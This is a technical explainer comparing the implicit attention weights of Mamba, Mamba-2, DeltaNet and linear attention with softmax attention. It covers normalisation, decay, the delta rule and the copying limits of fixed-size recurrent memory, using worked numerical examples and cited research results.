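$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = \sum_{j \le t} \Big(\prod_{m=j+1}^{t} a_m\Big) (q_t^\top k_j)\, v_j .$$

With a decay of 0.5 at every step, the states in the example become (2, 0), then (1, 4), then (−0.5, 1). The query (1, 0) now gives −0.5 instead of 1. In the attention route, the decay factors for the three positions are 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the scores are 1, 0 and 1, so the output is also 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5. For the query (0, 1), both routes give 1 instead of 3.

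The weights resemble those of an LSTM cell, with a product of decays that favors recent positions. In the LSTM, however, the ratio between the weights of two earlier positions never changes within one dimension. Here the ratio for positions $i < j$ is

$$\frac{w_{t,i}}{w_{t,j}} = \frac{q_t^\top k_i}{q_t^\top k_j} \prod_{m=i+1}^{j} a_m .$$

The decays after $j$ cancel as before, but the query stays in the formula and changes at each step. At step 3 of the example, the query (1, 1) gives the first position a weight of 0.25 and the second a weight of 0.5. The query (3, 1) gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.5, so the older position now has the larger weight. An older position outweighs a newer one only if its score is high enough to make up for the extra decay, which in this case means more than twice as high.

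The LSTM's restriction still applies within each entry of $S_t$, where all the older contributions shrink together and keep their ratios. The flexibility comes from the query, which combines the entries differently at each step. But if two positions have the same key, every query gives them the same score, so the ratio between their weights is fixed again.

### The implicit weights of Mamba

Mamba was not designed as attention, but its unrolled recurrence has the same ingredients. It processes each channel, meaning each entry of the input vectors, with a separate recurrence. The input $x_t$ of a channel is a single number, and its state $h_t$ is a vector with $N$ entries:

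$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

$A_t$ is a diagonal matrix, so each entry of the state decays on its own. Unrolling this as before, Ali and colleagues obtain

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = C_i \Big(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\Big) B_j .$$

$C_i$ acts as the query and depends on the reading position $i$. $B_j$ acts as the key and depends on the writing position $j$, and $x_j$ is the value. The product in the middle is the decay between the two positions.

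Suppose the state has two entries, with $C_i = (1, 2)$ and $B_j = (0.5, 0.25)$. Without decay, the weight would be 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the first entry keeps 0.72 of its content between the two positions and the second keeps 0.2, the weight is 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.46. Mamba's weight is therefore a sum of $N$ query–key products, one per state entry, each with its own decay.

The network computes all three parts from the full input vectors, using a step size $\Delta_t$ that it also computes from the input. With a large step size, the network writes the current input into the state more strongly and the old state decays faster, much as an LSTM with tied gates forgets more when it writes more. Ali and colleagues also present the weight as a query times a "history" term times a key, all as direct functions of the input. That version is approximate because they replace one function with a simpler one, while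 the formula above is exact for the recurrence.

They also estimate that a small Mamba model for images has roughly $100N$ times as many weight matrices as a comparable Transformer. The Mamba model has 384 channels per layer, each of which sums $N$ matrices, while the Transformer has three heads. This count overstates how varied the weights are, because the channels share most of what determines their queries and keys and differ only in their step sizes and decay rates. Dao and Gu compare this arrangement to attention heads with separate values but shared queries and keys.

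The decay part has no counterpart in a query–key score, because it depends on every input between the two positions. Ali and colleagues illustrate its use with a counting task, in which the output must be the length of the current run of ones in a sequence of zeros and ones. A state with a single number is enough if the decay equals the input:

$$h_t = x_t h_{t-1} + x_t .$$

For the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, the states are 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. The zero removes everything before it, whatever the later inputs are. (The recurrence printed in their proof lacks the factor $x_t$ in front of $h_{t-1}$ and would count all the ones so far.)

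They also prove that one attention head with no information about word order cannot do this task. At the last position, it gives the same output for 0, 1, 1 as for 1, 0, 1, although the correct answers are 2 and 1. Real Transformers add position information, so the proof mainly shows that query–key scores alone are not enough.

### State-space duality

Mamba-2, the design that Dao and Gu introduce, simplifies the decay. At each step, every entry of a head's state shrinks by the same factor $a_t$. A common factor can leave the product, so

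$$\alpha_{ij} = (a_i a_{i-1} \cdots a_{j+1})\, (C_i^\top B_j).$$

This is the linear attention with decay from the worked example under different names. For a whole sequence, the formulas are

$$Y = (L \circ C B^\top)\, X \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = (L \circ Q K^\top)\, V,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Each row of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contains the query, key or value of one position, and $C$, $B$ and $X$ take their places in the state-space model. The matrix $L$ is the mask. In ordinary causal attention without softmax, it has ones for present and past positions and zeros for future ones. In Mamba-2, the ones for past positions become products of decays. With a decay of 0.5, the third row of $L$ is 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and multiplying it by the scores 1, 0 and 1 gives the weights 0.25, 0 and 1 from the example.

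Dao and Gu call this correspondence state-space duality. It links a type of state-space model that can also run as attention with a form of attention that can also run as a recurrence. They describe the mask as replacing the position information that Transformers add, with the advantage that the mask depends on the text. If every decay equals 1, the mask is the ordinary causal one and the layer is plain linear attention. If the decay is a constant below 1, each step back reduces the weight by the same proportion, as in the earlier model RetNet.

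The duality requires the decay to be a single number per step. The original Mamba has a separate decay for each entry of the state, so no single mask multiplies the whole score. The implicit weights still exist, but the layer is a sum of $N$ masked attentions, each with single-entry keys and queries. Mamba-2 uses a single decay per step and is less flexible, because a head cannot keep one entry of its state while clearing another.

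The simpler decay lets Mamba-2 run its main computation two to eight times as fast as Mamba, because the computation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which GPUs do best. The state can also be eight times as large or more. In tests, a 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model outperformed both a Mamba model of about the same size and Pythia-6.9B, a Transformer with more than twice as many parameters, so the rest of the design made up for any loss from the simpler decay there.

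### Which weights depend on the input

Almost any linear recurrence has implicit weights, so having them does not by itself make a layer much like attention. Theorem 1 of Ali and colleagues classifies layers by whether the coefficients that combine positions depend on the input, which is also the test in Wolf and colleagues' definition of attention.

In S4, an early state-space model, the weight on an input $n$ steps back is always $C A^n B$, regardless of the input's content. Hyena, a model built on long convolutions, also has fixed weights but adds a gate that depends on the input. Suppose the fixed weights on three positions are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A gate of 0.2 on the output turns them into 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and a gate of 0.8 turns them into 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The gate changes the size of the weights but not their ratios. In Mamba, the weights themselves depend on the input, so their ratios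 can also change.

The formulas also show which words affect a given weight. The table covers the weight that output position $t$ puts on an earlier position $j$ in a single layer. It includes only the part of the layer that combines positions, plus Hyena's output gate.

| Layer | Positions whose content can change the weight |
|---|---|
| S4 | None |
| Hyena, with a gate on its output | $t$ |
| Linear attention without a denominator | $j$ and $t$ |
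| Mamba and Mamba-2 | $j$, $t$ and everything between them |
| Softmax attention | Everything up to $t$ |

By this measure, Mamba falls between linear attention and softmax attention. In both Mamba and softmax attention, a word in the middle of a sentence can change how much the first word contributes to the output at the last word. In Mamba this happens through the decay, and in softmax attention it happens because the weights must sum to one.

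However, Theorem 1 classifies the individual parts of a layer, which shows little about what they can do together. In *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) studied recurrent networks with fixed decays and multiplicative gates before and after the recurrence. The mixing is fixed, so the theorem's criteria would group these networks with Hyena, but with the right parameters they compute linear self-attention exactly. The first gate multiplies entries of the key by entries of the value. Hidden units with a decay of 1 add up these products over time, while units with a decay of 0 keep only the current query. The second gate multiplies the sums by the query, and a final layer adds up the results.

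The direct version needs $d^2 + d$ hidden units for inputs with $d$ entries, and a compact version needs $d(d+1)/2 + d$. To test whether training leads to this solution, Zucchet and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units to imitate a linear attention layer with $d = 4$. They could then remove 86 units without changing what the network computed. The remaining 14 were the units the compact version requires, ten for stored products and four for the query. All 14 had decays of 0 or 1.

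The experiment shows that networks with fixed mixing can implement linear attention if their gates can multiply keys by values. It does not show that networks trained on language learn to do this, because the inputs were random vectors and the target was itself an attention layer. A single LSTM layer can also represent linear attention, by storing each product in its own dimension of the cell and using the output gate for the query. But this requires very specific parameter values, which trained LSTMs did not learn. GRUs cannot represent linear attention even when stacked, because they cannot multiply keys by values.

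Ali and colleagues hypothesize that input-dependent mixing lets both Transformers and Mamba learn a task from examples in the prompt. Theorem 1 does not test this hypothesis.

### The delta rule

In all the matrix memories described so far, writing a value only adds it to what is already stored. If a network stores the value 2 under the key (1, 0) and later stores 4 under the same key, reading with (1, 0) gives 6, even if the 4 was meant to replace the 2. Decay weakens the old value, but it weakens everything else in the memory too.

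Schlag and colleagues addressed this with the delta rule, an error-correcting rule from 1960. The network first reads what the memory currently returns for the new key, $S_{t-1} k_t$. It then writes only the difference between the new value and that old one, multiplied by a writing strength $\beta_t$ that it computes from the input:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, (v_t - S_{t-1} k_t)\, k_t^\top .$$

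If the key has length 1, reading with the same key right after the update gives $(1 - \beta_t)$ times the old value plus $\beta_t$ times the new one. This is the GRU's tied-gate update, restricted to a single direction in the memory. Content stored under keys orthogonal to $k_t$ does not change.

The rule is also one step of gradient descent on the error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t \rVert^2$, with $\beta_t$ as the learning rate. The purely additive update is a gradient step too, but its objective only rewards agreement between $S k_t$ and $v_t$. *FG²-GDN* (2026) describes that objective as unbounded. The additive update therefore keeps adding the value even when the memory already returns it correctly.

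The update is still linear in the old state, so it can be unrolled. Collecting the terms that contain $S_{t-1}$ gives

$$S_t = S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, and the weight on $v_j$ in the output $S_t q_t$ is

$$w_{t,j} = \beta_j\, k_j^\top \Big[\prod_{m=j+1}^{t} (I - \beta_m k_m k_m^\top)\Big] q_t .$$

The factors between $j$ and $t$ are matrices here, whereas in Mamba-2 they are numbers that shrink the weight. Each matrix removes some of the content in the direction of one later key, so the amount of $v_j$ that remains depends on which keys the network wrote in between.

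For example, suppose a model writes the same key twice, first with the value 2 and then with the value 4. The key has length 1, the query equals the key, and the first writing strength is 1.

| Second writing strength | Weight on the first value | Weight on the second value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

At a write strength of 1, the second write completely erases the first, even though the query matches both keys equally well. At strengths above 1, the old value gets a negative weight. The original design kept the strength between 0 and 1, but Irie and Gershman say a range up to 2 is now typical. The wider range lets the network track conditions that flip back and forth, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.

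Negative weights can also arise at ordinary strengths if the keys overlap only partly. For example, suppose the first key is (1, 0), the second is (0.6, 0.8), the query is (0, 1), and both strengths are 1. The query has a score of 0 with the first key, so linear attention would give the first value a weight of 0. The delta rule gives it a weight of −0.48, because writing the second key subtracted part of the first value along that key's direction, which overlaps with the query.

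#### Two exact sets of weights

Yang and colleagues show that the same memory has another exact description. Let $u_j = \beta_j (v_j - S_{j-1} k_j)$ be the correction that the network writes at step $j$. The memory is then just the sum of the products $u_j k_j^\top$, and the output is

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} (q_t^\top k_j)\, u_j .$$

This is ordinary linear attention with corrections in place of values. In the example with the values 2 and 4 and full writing strength, the corrections are 2 and 4 − 2 = 2. Both have a weight of 1, so the output is again 4. The first position therefore has a weight of 0 in one exact description and the same weight as the second position in the other.

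The two descriptions are compatible because one weights the original values and the other weights the corrections. The second correction already contains the first value with a minus sign, which cancels the first correction. Anyone who plots "the weights" of a delta-rule layer has to choose between the two sets, and their heat maps can look very different. The weights on the original values are better for showing which earlier word's value is still in the output.

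#### Adding decay

The correction formula also helped make these models, called DeltaNets, practical. The original training method had to run step by step, but Yang and colleagues used the formula to develop one that processes chunks in parallel. They used the new method to train a DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, and it outperformed Mamba on perplexity and on standard language tasks.

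The delta rule changes the memory only along one key at a time, so it is slow to clear out a topic that no longer matters. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, added the decay from Mamba-2:

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top .$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1, and the weight on $v_j$ is also multiplied by every later decay. The model, Gated DeltaNet, can clear all stored associations with a small $\alpha_t$ or replace a single one with $\alpha_t$ near 1.

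Tests with models of 1.3 billion parameters suggest that decay and the delta rule do different jobs. In a test of retrieving a pass key from 8,000 tokens of text, DeltaNet scored 98.8%, Gated DeltaNet 91.8% and Mamba-2 30.4%. In a different test, finding a number in 4,000 tokens, DeltaNet scored 18.6%, Mamba-2 56.2% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. Decay seems to lose isolated facts over long distances, while the delta rule alone handles clutter poorly. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that combining them has a drawback, because the decay again affects the whole memory and the update is no longer strictly selective.

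Published formulas for Gated DeltaNet differ in whether the network compares the new value with what the memory returns before or after the decay, and this changes the weights. The original formula uses the memory after the decay, while Irie and Gershman's summary table and *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) use the memory before it. With a decay of 0.5 and full writing strength, writing to the same key again multiplies the old value's weight by 0 in the original version and by −0.5 in the other. Anyone who computes implicit weights for a particular model needs to check which version its code uses.

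Newer variants also separate erasing from writing. *ReWY* (2026), a paper on faster training, writes DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet as one recurrence with an erase gate and a write gate, and in both models $\beta_t$ serves as both gates. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives the two gates separate values for each coordinate. A network can then erase half of an old value and write the new one in full, giving them weights of 0.5 and 1, whereas in the tied version the two weights must sum to 1. In a model with 31.6 billion parameters that also contained ordinary attention layers, this design had a higher average score than Mamba-2 and KDA, a related delta-rule layer, in every test category. Most of the improvement came from the erase gate.

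Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both released with open weights in 2025, use delta-rule layers for about three of every four layers and ordinary attention for the rest. Qwen3-Next uses Gated DeltaNet, and Kimi Linear uses KDA, which gives each key coordinate its own decay. In such hybrids, implicit weights describe only the recurrent layers, while the attention layers compute their own softmax weights, so tracing an output back to a word means following it through both kinds of layer. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for scoring the influence of input tokens, traces outputs through Gated DeltaNet layers by passing each contribution backward through every memory update between the write and the read.

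## Weights that do not sum to one

Softmax turns a set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. It also makes positions compete, so a higher score for one position lowers the weights of the others, and it exaggerates the differences between scores. Most recurrent layers lack a softmax, and many don't divide by a total, so they lose some or all of these properties, and some of these losses matter much more than others.

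### What each part of softmax does

Suppose a query has scores of 2, 1 and −2 with positions A, B and C. The table compares softmax with four rules that each leave something out. The weights are rounded.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Raw scores divided by their total | 2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Exponentials without division | 7.4 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 10.2 |
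| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Softplus of the scores, divided by the total | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 1 |

If the scores can be negative, positive and negative scores can cancel in the total. With a score of −2.9 for C, the total would be 0.1 and the weights would be 20, 10 and −29. With a score of −3, the total would be zero and the weights would be undefined.

Exponentiating the scores without dividing by their sum gives weights in the same ratios as softmax, but the size of the output depends on the length of the text. If a thousand positions each have a score of 0, each has a weight of 1, so the output is a thousand times the average of their values.

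Equal weights sum to one without competing, because the scores have no effect, and weights can also compete without summing to one. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) describes Evan Miller's 2023 proposal to add 1 to the denominator of softmax. The weights in the example would then be 0.66, 0.24 and 0.01. If every score were very low, all the weights would be close to zero, whereas ordinary softmax weights always sum to one, even when nothing in the text is relevant.

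Softplus, the function $\log(1 + e^x)$, is positive like the exponential but grows almost linearly for large scores. Doubling all the scores raises the ratio of A's weight to B's from 2.7 to 7.4 under softmax, but only from 1.6 to 1.9 under softplus.

*Softmax Linear Attention* (2026) attributes linear attention's trouble with precise retrieval to a lack of competition between positions. Without division by the sum of the weights, no position loses weight when another matches better. That explanation seems incomplete. *Don't Read Everything* (2026) points out that, for a given query, the division shifts the logarithm of every weight by the same amount, so it does not change their ranking. If position A scores 1 higher than position B, A's softmax weight is about 2.7 times B's, whatever position C's score is. The division sets the overall size of the output, which other operations can also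 do.

### The denominator as a second running sum

The linear attention of Katharopoulos and colleagues divides $S_t\,\phi(q_t)$ by $z_t^\top \phi(q_t)$, where $z_t$ is the running sum of the transformed keys. In the earlier example, the keys were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and the values were 2, 4 and −1. If $\phi$ leaves these vectors unchanged, the final states are $S = (1, 3)$ and $z = (2, 2)$. The query (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with $S$ and 2 with $z$, so the output is 0.5. This is the average of 2 and −1, the values whose keys have a dot product of 1 with the query. If the state decays, $z$ must decay by the same factors, or the divisor would still fully count positions that have mostly faded from the state.

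The query (1, −1) has scores of 1, −1 and 0, which sum to zero. Zhang, Ta and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* that the normalised form behaves like attention only if the total is non-negative. Designers therefore usually choose a $\phi$ with no negative entries, such as one that replaces negative entries with zeros. This loses information, because the layer can no longer detect when a query and a key have opposite signs in some entry. Liu and Zhou (2026) count the freedom to use any $\phi$ as a benefit of dropping the denominator in *Ghost in the Kernel*.

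### Unbounded gradients

Qin, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil in Linear Transformer*, found another problem with the denominator, which concerns training. Let $s_j$ be the score of position $j$ and $p_j$ its weight after division. A small change in a score changes the weights at these rates:

| | Effect of $s_j$ on $p_j$ | Effect of $s_k$ on $p_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $p_j(1-p_j)$ | $-p_j p_k$ |
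| Linear attention with denominator | $p_j(1-p_j)/s_j$ | $-p_j p_k/s_k$ |

The negative terms on the right represent competition between positions. For softmax, neither rate can exceed 1/4 in size. For linear attention, the limit is 1/4 divided by the score, so it grows without bound as the score approaches zero.

For example, if two positions each have a score of 1 and one score rises by 0.01, linear attention moves that position's weight from 0.5 to about 0.5025. If both scores start at 0.01, the same change moves the weight to 0.67. Softmax gives about 0.5025 in both cases.

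The expression $p_j(1-p_j)/s_j$ also equals $(1-p_j)$ divided by the total score, so the effect is large only when the total is small. One weak match among many strong ones does not make it large. Qin and colleagues' proof uses a case with a small total, in which every key is the same tiny vector.

They also measured how much the gradients varied over 50,000 training steps. The relative standard deviation was 0.58 for the linear attention of Katharopoulos and colleagues and 0.25 for softmax attention. It was 0.20 for their own replacement, which removes the denominator and normalises the output vector instead. They used RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square:

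$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(o) = \frac{o}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} o_i^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in $o$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Many implementations also multiply each entry by a learned scale.

Linear attention had a validation perplexity of 4.98 with its denominator, 797.08 without it, and 4.94 with output normalisation instead. Something has to control the size of the output, but the two methods performed almost equally well. The remaining gap to softmax attention was much larger than the difference between them. Using softmax attention in only the early layers lowered the perplexity to 3.76, and using it in only the later layers lowered it to 3.90. Qin and colleagues attribute this gap to linear attention spreading its weights too evenly over the text.

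### Why output normalisation makes the denominator redundant

Let $o$ be a head's output before any division, and let $D$ be the total of its weights. If $D$ is positive,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(o/D) = \frac{o}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i o_i^2 + D^2\epsilon}}.$$

Dividing the weighted sum by $D$ before RMSNorm has the same effect as multiplying RMSNorm's $\epsilon$ by $D^2$, which hardly matters if $\epsilon$ is small enough. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both normalise to about (0.85, 1.13). The same holds for exponential weights, so softmax attention followed by RMSNorm gives almost the same result with or without the softmax denominator.

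*Retentive Network* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which introduced RetNet, uses this property for numerical precision. RetNet divides each row of weights by the absolute value of the row's total, or by 1 if 1 is larger. This keeps the numbers in a convenient range, and the normalisation that follows cancels the division.

The argument fails in several situations:

- If $D$ is negative, dividing by it reverses the sign of the output, and RMSNorm preserves the reversal. Sun and colleagues avoid this by using the absolute value.
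- If one normalisation covers several heads together, dividing each head by its own total changes their relative sizes. Outputs of 3 and 4 from two heads become 3 and 0.4 if their totals are 1 and 10. RetNet normalises each head separately.
- If the layer adds something to the output before normalising it, the division changes the proportions of the mixture.
- If the output is tiny, $\epsilon$ is no longer negligible. With $\epsilon$ at one millionth, an output with a root mean square of 0.001 normalises to 0.71 instead of 1. Dividing it by 100 first would bring the result down to 0.01.

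The size of $\epsilon$ can matter because outputs far below its square root stay small after normalisation, which allows gates to keep a layer's output near zero. *Tiled Flash Linear Attention* (2025) examines this in mLSTM, the matrix-memory layer of xLSTM. In the version with sigmoid gates, whose values lie between 0 and 1, adding a denominator did not change how the output depended on the gates. In the version with exponential gates, the output depended on the input gate only when the original denominator was used.

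### What else output normalisation contributes

If output normalisation were needed only to contain very large scores, a layer whose scores cannot become large should work without it. Lu, Kobyzev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *REGLA* by training gated linear attention with and without output normalisation, using a $\phi$ based on exponentials that keeps every score between 0 and the number of entries in the key.

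| Training | Perplexity with output normalisation | Perplexity without |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, on WikiText-103 | 33.9 | 40.6 |
| From pretrained weights, on SlimPajama | 36.9 | 73.0 |

The normalisation therefore does more than limit the scores. Lu and colleagues suspect that without the denominator, the variance of the output depends on the position in the text. This is plausible because a sum with 100 times as many terms of similar size is about 10 times as large if their signs are random and 100 times as large if they agree. Lu and colleagues did not test this explanation separately, and each run used only 8 million tokens.

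Decay also limits this growth. If every score is 1 and the state keeps 0.9 of its content at each step, the weights never sum to more than 10. Zhang and colleagues describe decay as one way that layers without a denominator control the size of their state.

### Evidence that softmax matters

Mongaras and Larson tested the denominator and the exponential separately. They trained language models with about 300 million parameters on three datasets, changing only the attention. When they kept the exponential and replaced the denominator with a plain vector norm on the output, the loss followed that of softmax attention almost exactly. A learned gate in place of the denominator did slightly worse and caused spikes in the loss. Replacing the exponential with a score that splits into separate functions of the query and key clearly hurt performance, with or without output normalisation. The norm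 also matched softmax in models with about 2 billion parameters, although the researchers cut some of the larger runs short.

They explain the value of the exponential by writing it as a series:

$$e^{q^\top k} = 1 + q^\top k + \frac{(q^\top k)^2}{2} + \frac{(q^\top k)^3}{6} + \cdots$$

Ordinary linear attention keeps only the term $q^\top k$. The squared term contains products of pairs of entries, so it can respond to combinations of features. Each term can run as a recurrence, but the state grows quickly with the power. With 64 entries per key, the squared term needs 4,096 numbers for each entry of the value, and the cubed term needs 262,144. In the reported tests, the terms up to the tenth power were enough to match softmax.

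#### Finding one relevant position

Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, analyzed a task in which the input is a sequence of $L$ random vectors and the correct answer depends on only one of them. In one version, this is the vector with the largest inner product with a hidden direction. The model must learn that direction to find the vector, and a second direction to read the answer from it.

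Softmax attention can solve this version perfectly at any length. Linear attention, with a weight of 1 plus the score and no denominator, has a lowest error of

$$1 - \frac{1 + f(L)^2}{L},$$

where $f(L)$ is the average size of the largest of $L$ standard normal random numbers. An error of 1 is what a model would get by always answering zero. The formula gives an error of about 0.34 for 2 positions, 0.66 for 10, 0.93 for 100 and 0.99 for 1,000. The many irrelevant vectors each add a little noise, and linear weights don't grow fast enough with the score for the relevant one to stand out.

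The theory also isolates the effect of making the weights sum to one. If nothing in the input reveals which vector matters, the best strategy is to average them all, which requires a weight of $1/L$ on each. Linear attention cannot adapt its weights to the length, so when lengths of 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, its error is 0.50, compared with 0.39 for softmax. If the length is fixed, the two errors are equal. Normalised softplus also copes with varying lengths, but it falls further behind softmax as sequences get longer, so the exponential has a benefit separate from that of normalisation.

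These results come from a single layer with random inputs and no learned queries. They also assume that the directions for finding and reading do not mix, and in simulated training they barely did. The linear model has neither decay nor output normalisation, so the exact errors do not carry over to recent recurrent models. Still, Duranthon and colleagues point to a similar pattern in a 2024 comparison of language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The alternatives to softmax attention roughly matched it on general language tests but did worse on retrieval. The alternatives also had a fixed-size state, which could explain some of the difference.

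#### The length of the query

In softmax attention, a longer query vector makes the weights more concentrated. Doubling the query in the example with A, B and C doubles the scores and raises A's weight from 0.72 to 0.88. In linear attention with a denominator, the length of the transformed query $\phi(q_t)$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Meng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Norm×Direction*, identify this as one reason linear attention has flatter weights. In an image model with softmax attention, they found that longer queries had more concentrated weights, while the length of the keys had no consistent effect.

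Removing the denominator would not help if the layer normalises its output, because the length of $\phi(q_t)$ would cancel in that normalisation instead. Meng and colleagues built the query's length into $\phi$ as an exponent, so that longer queries again sharpen the weights. Their models gained up to 7.5% in accuracy over comparable ones on the ImageNet image benchmark. The design also keeps scores non-negative in a new way, so the query's length may account for only part of the gain.

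### The limits of softmax

Softmax also has trouble with long texts. In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism*, Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) proved that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/L$ as the text's length $L$ grows. If all scores lie between −2 and 2, a position gets the most weight when it scores 2 and all the others score −2. Even then, its weight is only 5.2% in a text of 1,000 positions and 0.05% in one of 100,000.

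This does not contradict the perfect result in the single-position task, because the scores in that task can become arbitrarily large. It also gives no advantage to linear attention with a denominator, because the proof covers any method that applies a fixed positive function to each score and divides by the total.

Larger scores make the weights more selective, and so does a lower temperature $T$, the number that divides the scores before the softmax. But lowering $T$ also makes the weights more sensitive to small changes in the scores. Mudarisov and colleagues bound this sensitivity by $1/(4T)$, up to a maximum of $\sqrt{2}$. Softmax gradients are therefore bounded, as Qin and colleagues found, but sharper attention can still make training less stable.

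Mudarisov and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a Transformer from 2019, on chapters of *War and Peace*. They selected the positions with the largest weights and measured how far the weighted sum of their vectors was from the vectors at the remaining positions. Once they selected more than about 6% of the text, the distances were statistically indistinguishable from those expected for a random selection. This suggests that attention can single out only a small part of a text, although the test measured distances between vectors, not the quality of the model's predictions.

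### Reading unnormalised weights

An unnormalised weight's share of the total depends on the other weights. A weight of 0.7 is 70% of the total at a position where the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, but 10% at a later position where they are 0.7, 2.8 and 3.5.

In linear attention without $\phi$ or a denominator, the size and sign of a weight are partly arbitrary. Doubling every key and halving every value leaves each product $v_j k_j^\top$ unchanged, so the layer has the same state and output for every text. This doubles every weight, so 0.7 becomes 1.4. Reversing the sign of every key and every value reverses the sign of every weight, again without changing the output. A negative weight is therefore not evidence that a word lowered the output, since a weight of −0.7 multiplied by a value of −2 contributes +1.4.

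Output normalisation also makes it harder to compare rows of a heat map, where each row contains the weights for one output position. Multiplying an entire row by ten barely changes what the next layer receives, so a bright row does not necessarily matter more than a dim one. Dividing each row by the root mean square of that position's unnormalised output corrects for this, because it applies the same rescaling as RMSNorm, apart from $\epsilon$ and any learned scale. The rescaled weights are comparable in size across rows of the same head, but they still cannot be read as shares.

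Dividing by the sum of the absolute weights produces shares, but they can mislead when contributions cancel. If three positions have the same value and weights of 0.7, −0.7 and 0.1, their shares are about 47%, 47% and 7%. The first two contributions cancel, so the output equals the third position's contribution, even though that position has the smallest share.

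## Fixed-size memory and whether the name self-attention fits

When a softmax attention layer generates text, it stores the key and value of every position so far in a key–value cache, because a later query may match any of them. If keys and values have 64 entries each, every position adds 128 numbers to a head's cache. Linear attention with vectors of the same size has a fixed state of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, so the cache is larger from the 33rd position on. At 100,000 positions, the cache holds 12.8 million numbers and the state still holds 4,096. This difference isn't visible in the unrolled formulas, because both layers compute a weighted sum over all the positions.

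### A limit on copying

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, derived a limit from this difference. A model reads a random string of $L$ symbols from an alphabet of $D$ symbols and must then output the same string. Suppose its state can take $|S|$ different values. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on the state, so it can produce at most $|S|$ different outputs. There are $D^L$ possible strings, all equally likely, so

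$$\text{error} \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}.$$

For example, a state of 1,000 bits has $2^{1000}$ possible values, and a random letter carries about 4.7 bits, so the state can hold 212 letters. If the strings are 220 letters long, the model can copy at most one in 18 billion correctly.

The argument doesn't depend on how the network updates its state, how many parameters it has or how long each step takes, so it covers the LSTM, Mamba and the delta rule. Jelassi and colleagues explicitly include linear attention. The argument assumes random strings and finite precision, which any real computer has. Ordinary text is partly predictable, so a model can compress it and may copy longer passages. *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention* (2025) uses the same kind of counting argument for looking up entries in a table, and concludes that the state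 must grow in proportion to the number of entries.

Jelassi and colleagues also constructed a two-layer Transformer that copies by lookup. It finds the last $n$ symbols of its output in the original string and outputs the symbol that came next there. This can fail only if the string contains the same $n$ symbols twice. For random strings, the probability of that is below $L^2 D^{-n}$, which is less than 0.8% with 26 letters, a length of 300 and $n = 5$. The counting argument still applies to this Transformer. Its cache grows with the string, and apart from logarithmic factors, it grows only as much as copying requires.

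### Copying in trained models

Real models are usually far from this limit. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of 1,000 numbers, each 32 bits, could store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. To test whether models use this capacity, they trained Transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM with about 40 million, to copy random strings of letters.

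On strings of up to 300 letters, the Transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as Mamba, and the LSTM did not learn the task. In another test, all the models learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. Once strings were slightly longer than that, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero, while the Transformers' accuracy fell more gradually. One Transformer, with position information designed for this kind of lookup, was still almost perfect at 1,000 letters. Its accuracy began to drop when strings contained repeated sequences of five or more letters, which suggests that it had learned roughly the same lookup method as the one in the construction.

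They also compared pretrained Mamba models with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same text. Given a phone book with at least 70 entries and asked for one person's number, the smallest Pythia model, with 410 million parameters, did better than the largest Mamba model, with 2.8 billion. This weakness did not show up in perplexity, which was generally slightly lower for Mamba models than for Pythia models of the same size. The largest Mamba model also scored zero at copying 300-token passages whose words had been shuffled. Its state had enough bits to store such a passage, so the counting argument cannot explain that failure.

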